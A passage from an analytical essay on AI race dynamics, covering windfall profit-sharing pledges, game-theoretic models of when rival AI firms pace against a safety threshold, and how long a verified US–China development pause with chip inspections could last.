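Companies could also promise to share their profits before anyone knows who will succeed. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known proposal, a binding commitment to donate part of any enormous future profits from AI. A firm would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of gross world product. It would then owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

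In the paper's example, a firm that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe $488 billion. If in 2019 it had a 1% chance of earning that much every year from then on, the expected cost of the promise was only about $650 million. The clause is therefore cheap to sign, but the cost of keeping it grows several hundredfold just when the firm becomes powerful enough to ignore it.

The clause would give the money to humanity at large rather than directly to rivals, but it can still make rivals less desperate to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier model of an AI race in which safety precautions slow a firm down. Suppose that each firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, and that the leader's capability is 0.2 ahead on a scale where full safety would set a firm back by 1. The leader then chooses a safety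 level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If every firm instead pledges 68% of the prize to causes it likes fairly well, each considers seeing the prize donated only 30% as bad as a disaster. Losing is then not much worse than winning, so the leader can choose full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to scrap the clause after learning who is ahead, although the leader would often like to weaken it. An important exception is a leader that is far ahead. With a lead of 0.5 or more in this example, it would have built its system safely without the clause, so the pledge only costs it money. The model also assumes that the winner pays, even though a firm that has already won safely gets 0.8 by paying and 1 by refusing.

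A court might not change that calculation much. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law, considers a developer that can either pay 10% of its windfall or break the contract and pay only if it loses in court. If the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of losing, breaking the contract has an expected cost of about 3% of the windfall, plus legal fees. A charity that sues before the windfall arrives may recover little, because judges could dismiss the expected profits as remote speculation. The developer could also sell its technology to a company that never signed. The paper suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, because a court is more likely to order their delivery, but it offers no foolproof remedy.

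A promise to share a windfall can weaken long before the windfall arrives. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, as Dennis and colleagues noted, the company was reportedly planning to abandon that structure to attract investors.

### Offers between states

Proposed agreements between states often combine rewards for members with restrictions on everyone else. Some of those Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would share technology with countries behind the frontier and require certified members to limit trade in AI products with uncertified states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to countries outside the agreement. Such controls make leaving less attractive without giving members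 anything they could take with them. But they depend on the countries that make chips, any of which could break the agreement by selling to outsiders, and they do little to keep in a member that makes its own chips.

A laggard state that accepts a reward is most at risk after giving up its own programme. Dennis and colleagues warn that the leader can then withdraw the benefits and leave it more dependent than before. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, therefore suggests small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt its most advanced programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke its word. Justen concedes that the usual ways of making promises credible may all fail as the leader approaches a decisive advantage. Concern for its reputation may not restrain the leader then either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that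 reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

To get a large sacrifice from the others, Justen thinks the leader may have to share power as well as benefits, such as by giving them a veto over important decisions about its most advanced systems. A veto has an advantage over weights or chips because a state cannot keep it after leaving the agreement. But it binds the leader only if the leader cannot ignore it.

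Critics worry that sharing technology will spread dangerous capabilities. Civilian nuclear assistance, which inspired the title of *The IAEA Solution*, raised the same fear. A leader can reduce the danger by offering narrow systems for medicine or defence, or monitored access to models a generation or more behind its best. But these precautions make the reward less valuable, so they work best with states that were not close to the frontier.

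Paying states for restraint also rewards strength, as a payment formula can, and Justen notes that states might speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. The Goldilocks effect gives them a reason to do so, because a state three discoveries behind the leader gets no deal but would get one if it closed the gap to two. The leader could instead reward every country that accepts the safety rules, whether or not it has a programme to give up. This removes the extra reward for threatening to race, but the leader then pays many countries that were never going to race, and each country's share may be too small to keep the one that would race in the agreement.

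Voters in the leading country may object to sharing technology or profits. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid in 2023. They expect leading states to be most reluctant to share when AI matters most strategically. Hosted access is the easiest reward to defend at home, because it can win foreign customers for the leader's companies. Those companies would lose revenue if the government cut a country off, which makes the leader a little less likely to renege, but also a little less willing to punish a country that cheats.

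## When would rival AI companies slow down without a contract?

Every arrangement so far has relied on one party promising another money, technology or a looser limit. Two companies might also hold back without such a promise, because a bad enough disaster would end both their businesses. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange, along with Amodei's warning that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, works out when profit-seeking firms would slow down without such an agreement.

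### A race against a moving safety line

In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so with time in years, one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, safety research takes two years to make safe what a firm can build in one year at full speed.

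A disaster can happen only when the frontier is above this safety line. It can then happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard λ is the rate at which disasters arrive. It rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further above the line, and it may jump as soon as the frontier crosses. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because models already above the line stay dangerous until safety research catches up with them.

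Until a disaster happens, firm *i* earns

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*, which has to exceed α − β, or endless growth would be worth an infinite amount.

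Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing plan, two firms tied below the safety line race up to it and then follow it at speed *g*. If they are tied above the line, they pause until the line reaches them, unless it is too far behind to be worth waiting for. When one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader decides how far to go before stopping to wait. A plan is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it, whatever their starting positions.

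### Three levels of danger

Suppose Alder and Birch start level on the safety line, with *r* = 0.3, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, and that the hazard is λ at any distance above the line. If both pace, their profits grow by about 10% a year, and all their future profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times the current year's. If both race, profits grow by about 20% a year but a disaster may end them, so the multiple is 1/(0.1 + λ). Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing for both companies once λ reaches 0.1, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year.

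The firms' actual behaviour depends on two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

In the example, these are 0.1 and 0.2. The first is also the point where pacing becomes better for both firms, because racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of both firms' profits and the danger subtracts λ. Below 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the line is not, because either firm could do better by racing whatever the other did.

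The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. By slowing to the speed of the safety line, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If λ is above 0.2, the leader does better by slowing, so pacing is still an equilibrium but the racing plan no longer is.

Between the cutoffs, both plans are equilibria. At λ = 0.15, joint racing is worth 4 and joint pacing 5, but Alder cannot get the 5 by slowing down alone. If Alder stays on the line while Birch races on from a tie, Birch pushes the frontier over the line anyway. Alder then faces the same danger with lower profits, and staying on the line is worth only 2.2. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race forever, slowing down is worth 0.3396 times the leader's initial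 profit rate, slightly less than the 0.3448 times it gets by racing on. If the rival would pace after catching up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

In the middle region, each firm wants to slow down if it expects the other to, so public statements could matter there even if nobody can enforce them. The calls to slow down that the heads of several AI companies made in September 2026 could have created that expectation, but they would change nothing below the first cutoff.

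Above the second cutoff, firms would not race from every position, because a leader would hold back, but two tied firms may still race if each expects the other to. In the version of the model with hidden capabilities, joint racing from a tie remains a Nash equilibrium however high the risk, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

### Which kinds of safety progress help

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in these comparisons with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the safety line the same value. They show that a faster-rising safety line, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing.

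A faster safety line reduces what a firm gives up by following it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.08, and a hazard of 0.15 is now well above both. Patience matters only if the danger increases during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the riskier years at the end. The hazard in the example is constant, so the cutoffs do not depend on *r*.

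Faster safety research may not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose the hazard rises by κ for each unit of distance above the line, with no jump at the line itself. As *g* approaches 1, a firm gives up almost nothing by following the line, but a racing firm pulls away from it very slowly and so runs very little risk. The two effects nearly cancel. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is an equilibrium for any κ up to about 0.17 when *g* is 0.5. That limit falls as safety research speeds up, but never below 0.04. So if a small overshoot is almost harmless, the firms can remain in a race even when safety research is nearly as fast as they are.

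Making it less dangerous to run ahead has the opposite effect from moving the line. Suppose better emergency measures reduce λ from 0.15, where the firms could pace and face no risk, to 0.09. The firms now race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 59%. If they had already been racing, the same measures would have reduced that chance from 78% to 59%. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of states racing to deploy a risky technology. In one of their examples, the players always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. If the chance is above about 20%, they can settle on a more cautious plan, which makes the race as a whole safer.

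### The same test at every later date

In the basic model, the firms' size does not affect their choice, so if pacing beats racing today, it always will. Fudenberg and Koh also consider more general profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, where α is now the least that a firm's own progress ever adds to its profit growth. Permanent pacing is then possible if and only if, at every point the firms will reach along the safety line, each firm values pacing from then on at least as much as racing. This is a dynamic participation constraint with racing as the outside option.

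A change that both firms can foresee may therefore rule out permanent pacing from the start. Suppose λ is 0.12, which is enough for pacing in the example, but α rises to 0.45 beyond some level of capability because more capable AI attracts customers faster. The first cutoff then rises to 0.125, so both firms would rather race from that level of capability on. Permanent pacing is then no longer an equilibrium today, even though today's profits and dangers are unchanged.

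In this general case, the firms deter breaches by threatening to race forever afterwards. As discussed earlier, this threat is weak because both firms would prefer to go back to pacing after a breach. The original pacing plan doesn't need the threat. If Alder runs ahead, Birch catches up and the two pace again. Alder gains little from its temporary lead and is exposed to the danger it creates.

### When one firm is ahead

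The follower in the pacing plan goes at full speed because catching up raises its profit without advancing the frontier. Its speed also gives the leader more reason to wait, because the two can pace together as soon as they are level.

The leader has to give up its lead in exchange for safety, and a large lead may be worth too much. Suppose Alder is on the safety line at λ = 0.15 and leads Birch by *G* years of full-speed work. Waiting for Birch is worth

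3.33 + 1.67 × exp(−0.6G)

times Alder's current profit, and racing forever is worth 4 times. Alder waits only if its lead is less than about 1.5 years of work, which Birch would need about three years to close. With a longer lead, it races. If the hazard is above 0.2, it waits however far ahead it is.

Delay has a similar effect. If the two firms are tied above the line at λ = 0.15, they pause only if safety research can catch up within about a year. Otherwise they race forever, though they would have paced if they had begun on the line.

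If the hazard is constant, a leader either waits immediately or never waits. If the hazard grows gradually, the leader may race a little further to collect the extra profit, then pause at a distance it chooses. The follower catches up during the pause, both wait for the safety line, and they pace from there.

### How much danger can remain

Firms can also follow plans that depend on everything that has happened so far, which allows many more equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for results that hold in all of them. If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff and the firms are impatient enough, the only outcome from a tie on the line is a perpetual race. Requiring this much impatience is a strict condition, since *r* in the example would have to be above 0.9 instead of 0.3.

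They also derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, starting from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself. A firm can always race, but it may do better by pausing first. A disaster would ruin its rival too, so the rival has reason to return to the safety line, which protects the firm that paused. A better guarantee for one firm makes pausing less risky for the other, which improves the guarantee again. Repeating this step gives a minimum payoff for both firms. No equilibrium can follow a path so dangerous that even the highest possible profits along it would average less than that minimum.

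The ceiling applies only if *r* exceeds α and *g* exceeds 0.5, and neither condition holds in the example. It also adds nothing when racing is an equilibrium, because it is then at least as high as the probability of disaster in a race. So it can reassure anyone only above the second cutoff, where the danger is already high enough to make a leader hold back.

Cooperation between the firms may increase the risk to everyone else. Between the two cutoffs, if *r* + λ is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing above the safety line while the other waits. Both firms expect more profit from taking turns than from pacing. In the model, the firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about the harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

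### Hidden progress

In the version of the model with hidden capabilities, a firm's newest work becomes public, earns profits and creates danger only after a fixed lag *L*. If Alder secretly races while Birch paces, Alder has built a lead of (1 − g)L by the time Birch can see anything. Birch then races too but never closes the gap.

Fudenberg and Koh's formula compares the value of this deviation with the value of pacing to find the longest lag at which pacing can continue. It gives the following limits for Alder and Birch.

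| Hazard λ | Value of joint racing (pacing is worth 5) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 1.1 years |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 3.1 years |
| 0.19 | 3.4 | 10 years |
| 0.20 or more | 3.3 or less | Any lag |

Hidden progress is most harmful when firms only slightly prefer pacing. At a hazard of 0.2 or more, a secret lead is too dangerous to be worthwhile, even if the rival never responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting evaluators such as METR.

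The limits in the table are probably too generous for AI. An AI system that a company uses only internally can already speed up its research, which would make a secret lead more valuable. The system can also do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists, a danger that the model behind the table also omits.

Faster detection always helps in this version, but not in the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never start again. If firms there learn of a rival's stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. If they learn sooner, each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a type of firm that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, better detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, because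 a firm then loses little by waiting for proof, and restore it only when detection becomes faster still. A firm that can resume development risks less by stopping first, which is a good reason to prefer reversible pauses.

### Races with a prize for finishing first

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race that no one wins. With the numbers used here, a firm a year's work ahead earns about 1.8 times as much as its rival, which stays in business. Many other AI race models assume that the first to reach some goal takes a decisive prize.

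The best-known early model is a one-shot game in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and that team's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. With two teams that have capabilities between 0 and 1 and consider losing as bad as a disaster, the risk depends on what the teams know. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities.

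Information about rivals increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' game but makes restraint easier in the model with hidden capabilities, because the first race happens only once and the second continues. In a one-shot race, a leader that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its safety margin. In a continuing race, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond later, and the rival expects this, so it has less reason to speed up.

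A prize can also weaken restraint in a long race. The states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait until they understand a technology well enough to use it safely, but waiting gives the other side a chance to win. If losing is damaging and the follower's cruder technology has a fair chance of working, the follower deploys it at once, although it would be more careful if it caught up. With a prize at stake, the follower may therefore be more dangerous than the leader, whereas a follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model adds no danger by racing because only the frontier matters.

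Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further, arguing that even an enormous shared catastrophe would not deter the racers. In Tan's model, the winner takes everything, and a player that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival deploys a dangerous system, so the size of the loss does not affect its decision. This resembles Alder's position in a tie with a rival that always races. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, and contrasts this with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement is largely about whether a rival would slow down in response and how much of the prize is left for whoever comes second.

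A prize doesn't always remove the middle region. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies take safe steps of 1 or unsafe steps of 1.5, and the one that is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize. Only the winner risks a setback, and that risk builds up with its unsafe steps. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses what appears to be the same game to compare a company that always plays safe with one that never does. Two safe companies earn 59 each, while a company that plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback, so safe play can last once the maximum risk reaches about 52%. But against an unsafe rival, a company earns only 5.4 by playing safe, compared with 68 times its chance of avoiding a setback if it plays unsafe too. Mutual unsafe play therefore remains an equilibrium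 until the risk reaches 92%, so either pattern can last between those two levels. Because the winner alone bears the danger, this game is only loosely comparable to one with a shared disaster.

### More firms, different beliefs and unequal speeds

A model with only two firms probably makes restraint look easier than it is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models many firms racing for a prize and finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

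Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the safety line rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, although AI companies do much of the safety research themselves and often need their newest models for it. If slowing capabilities also reduced the safety line's rate of increase from 0.5 to 0.3, pacing in the example would be worth 4.2 instead of 5, and the hazard would have to reach 0.14 for the firms to prefer it. If the firms moved idle researchers and chips to safety work, the line would rise faster and pacing would become more attractive.

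The firms in the model agree on how dangerous it is to run ahead, but real companies may disagree. If Birch puts the hazard at 0.15 and Alder at 0.05, Alder expects 6.7 from racing and 5 from pacing, so it races. The less worried company can thus start a race that the other would have avoided. Shared evidence about the danger might do more to prevent this than another promise would.

The model's most important assumption for a party that outgrows its rival is that both firms have the same top speed. If Birch's top speed is only 0.5, the speed of the safety line, and Alder's is still 1, Birch cannot speed up when Alder races. Alder therefore compares the hazard λ with all the growth its extra speed would bring, and holds back only if λ is at least 0.2. With an equal rival, pacing would be possible from 0.1. At a hazard of 0.15, two equal firms could pace indefinitely, but Alder would race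 if it had become twice as fast as Birch.

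## How long could a verified pause between two states last?

A company that has outgrown its rival may have little reason to wait for it. A government can order all its companies to stop, but it must then worry about the companies of the other great power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a detailed plan for that situation, called Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

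*Introducing Plan A* treats a joint regulatory regime as essential. Each side declares its computing power, admits inspectors to count chips and audit data centres, trains models only in audited clusters and makes its research transparent. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen says he wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, have already attacked the plan because they reject its fear of superintelligence.

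Even governments that share the fear have to ask whether a pause could last five years. Gan wrote *Agreements Have a Clock* partly to test Plan A. In the paper's main example, two countries can sustain a pause only until month 18.9.

### Why a leader can stop for longer than its lead

Gan's follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

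T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. The leader's raw lead is the time the follower would need at its present speed, G₀/(a + δG₀). It is always shorter than T, because the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower closes about 17 a month, 13 by copying and the rest by its own research. Its raw lag, the time it would need if it kept up that pace, is six months. But once it has closed half the gap, it has half as much left to copy and closes 10 units a month. Near the end it closes fewer than 4 a month, so closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

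Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and infers that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, but it matters because a follower can overtake a halted leader quickly only if it makes most of its own advances rather than copying the leader's.

A leader could use those 12 months to pause alone. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%, but the follower then catches up. If the leader instead only slows down, under a limit on monthly risk that doesn't bind the follower, the chance rises to 97%, because the follower catches up just when both have their most dangerous systems.

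A mutual pause can last longer. The chance of catastrophe is 7% after a 24-month pause and 2.3% after a 36-month pause, assuming that all danger ends once the first country completes its development safely. If the other country's programme remains dangerous until it is also complete, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%, so the pause achieves much less unless that country also becomes safer.

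### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

A mutual pause freezes the two countries' best models but not their stocks of chips, so a secret programme gets faster while the visible gap stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that doing research twice as fast takes four times the compute, which means research capacity doubles every year.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. The response window is that time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would be adequate at signing, but a year later the follower could catch up before the cheating was detected.

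The leader could delay the follower by restricting what reaches it. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Better security at the leader's laboratories might therefore help a pause more than export controls on chips, though Gan does not compare their costs.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

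Gan then asks whether each country would want to comply. In the example, each values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, and expects half the control in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both comply, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs for the other outcomes are calculated in the same way.

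| Outcome | Worth to a country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Suppose instead that inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The chance that it stays hidden throughout a response window of *w* months is exp(−mw). If it does, the cheat gets 3.2. If it doesn't, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

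2.5 ≥ 3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1.0 × [1 − exp(−mw)],

which means that the chance of staying hidden can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms gives the lower limit on monitoring:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

The upper limit comes from the cost. Each country pays 27 times *m* for the inspections, and gains only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from having an agreement at all. Neither will pay more than it gains, so

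m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
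| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, for 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

The threat to restart also has to be credible. It is credible in the example, because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6.

This account involves surprisingly little monitoring. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it, because a country loses much more from a failed breakout than it gains from a successful one. But a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring that either country would pay for, a breakout at the start would have a 51% chance of success. A government would not sign if it doubted that its rival weighs gains and losses this way, or if it couldn't tolerate those odds.

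### Two years or five

The 36-month pause in the example fails about halfway through, but a shorter one might not fail at all. From month 18.9, a secret programme needs 6.89 months to overtake the leader. If the pause is due to end within that time, the leader restarts while it is still ahead. On Gan's numbers, a pause of up to about 26 months would therefore pass the test throughout. This estimate is slightly generous, because a cheat would still have narrowed the gap by the restart, and the example's payoffs do not cover that case.

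Two years would also bring most of the benefit. In the scenario, a 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, and a third year lowers it by less than five more percentage points.

A five-year pause would be much harder to sustain. If compute doubled every six months, each side would end with about a thousand times as much computing power as it started with. Extending Gan's calculation gives a response window of little more than one month near the end, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what it does in the example. Gan's pause also begins earlier than Plan A's, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so these figures don't transfer exactly, but they suggest that Plan A depends on holding down the growth of compute or on making inspection very cheap.

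### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month at which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
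| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the 36-month pause can in effect run to its end, because after month 31.8 the planned restart comes before any breakout could succeed. But cheaper monitoring may not be ready in time. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but chips that report their own location would have to be newly made or fitted with an extra processor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, cites an estimate that secure mechanisms of this kind would take two to five years to develop, so governments would do better to develop them before signing an agreement.

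If the agreement obliges the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10% in the example. The payoff for complying then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and inspections are worth more to both sides. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The gain disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

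Gan leaves out payments between the countries. A bond like the one Alder posted could also shorten the critical window. If each country deposited something worth 0.5 and forfeited it when caught cheating, the window would fall to about 5.4 months, the same reduction that matched safety research achieves. The bond would have to be held somewhere the cheating country could not seize it.

The lower rows of the table are the most relevant to a party whose capabilities grow. A follower that builds up its own research relies less on copying, and its research doesn't slow down as the gap closes. If it had the leader's compute and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with such a follower could at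 least begin.

Between complete equals, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so how long a pause can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement can start, but if it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. When the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement ends eight months earlier. A pause is therefore most fragile when the follower could quickly catch up but still expects to do worse than the leader in a race.

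### How much weight the date can bear

Gan says that the inputs are illustrative and that the date they produce is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. No evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The game's risks are also milder than those of the scenario around it. With the scenario's figures, an open race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately.

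The example also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier, which is questionable. If the leader waited out the 36 months and then restarted, it would still finish development first, at month 39.6. The follower's lead would be temporary, so the example applies only if a temporary lead is worth having, for instance because the follower could use it to coerce the leader. A government that cared only about who finishes first would have less to fear from a breakout, so a longer pause could hold.

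Gan lists several other simplifications. Findings are always true and public, so there are no false alarms. Compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the treaty provides, and the cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the military secrets inspectors might learn. The leader's window stays at 12 months, although its secret programme would benefit from growing compute too. If that window also shrinks, the date can move to month 12.4. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the states may never start a pause even if it could hold.

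The game also treats each review of the agreement separately. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each side would have future cooperation to protect. They could also make it harder, because a pause that both countries expect to collapse at month 19 may unravel sooner, as the agreement between Alder and Birch could.

The mechanism still holds despite all this. In every case Gan tries that has a window, the window is shorter after two years than at the start.

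### A treaty that limits the chips themselves

In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows. If the treaty stopped that growth, the window would stop shrinking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes close to this. It allows the treaty's governing council to cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member can stockpile them for a quick breakout. It also bans research into better chips.

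The draft also addresses better algorithms, a second source of growth that Gan's frozen frontiers leave out. Historically, they have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires no approval for those below 10²². If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match what took 10²⁴ at the signing in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, can complete the smaller run in about a week. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, but concedes that such bans are hard to verify, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might make the next discovery.

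Under the draft, members have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors monitor the chips there continuously, and any they can't monitor must be switched off. A large secret programme would be difficult to hide. According to the draft, intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but sites with fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. Plan A's readers worry about much larger secret programmes. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate that a secret project in that scenario would have the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

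The governing council is the weak point. It begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either can block a cap on chip production. A member building chips faster than its rival has a strong incentive to block the cap, and that is when the cap is most needed. The parties could avoid this by writing the cap into the treaty when they sign it, before either knows which of them would gain from exceeding the cap.

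The council must also reach consensus before ordering a challenge inspection, which is a surprise visit to a suspected site. If the United States suspects China, for example, China has to approve the inspection. Once the council approves one, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same proposal, has a 15-member council that can order an inspection by majority vote. Majority voting would catch more cheating, though a great power might refuse to join on those terms. Under the two-member version, each side would rely mainly on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum under the draft.

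### Leaving, and being stopped

Both drafts let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. On paper, even a member that had grown a great deal would gain little by leaving, because it would lose the capacity it had built up inside the agreement.

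But the clause works only if a departing member obeys it, and the member most tempted to leave is the one with the most to hand over. A state that wanted to race would probably keep its chips and skip the notice. In Gan's example, the 12-month notice period is as long as catching up would take at the start of the pause, and twice as long as it would take after two years. The draft's commentary acknowledges this problem. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

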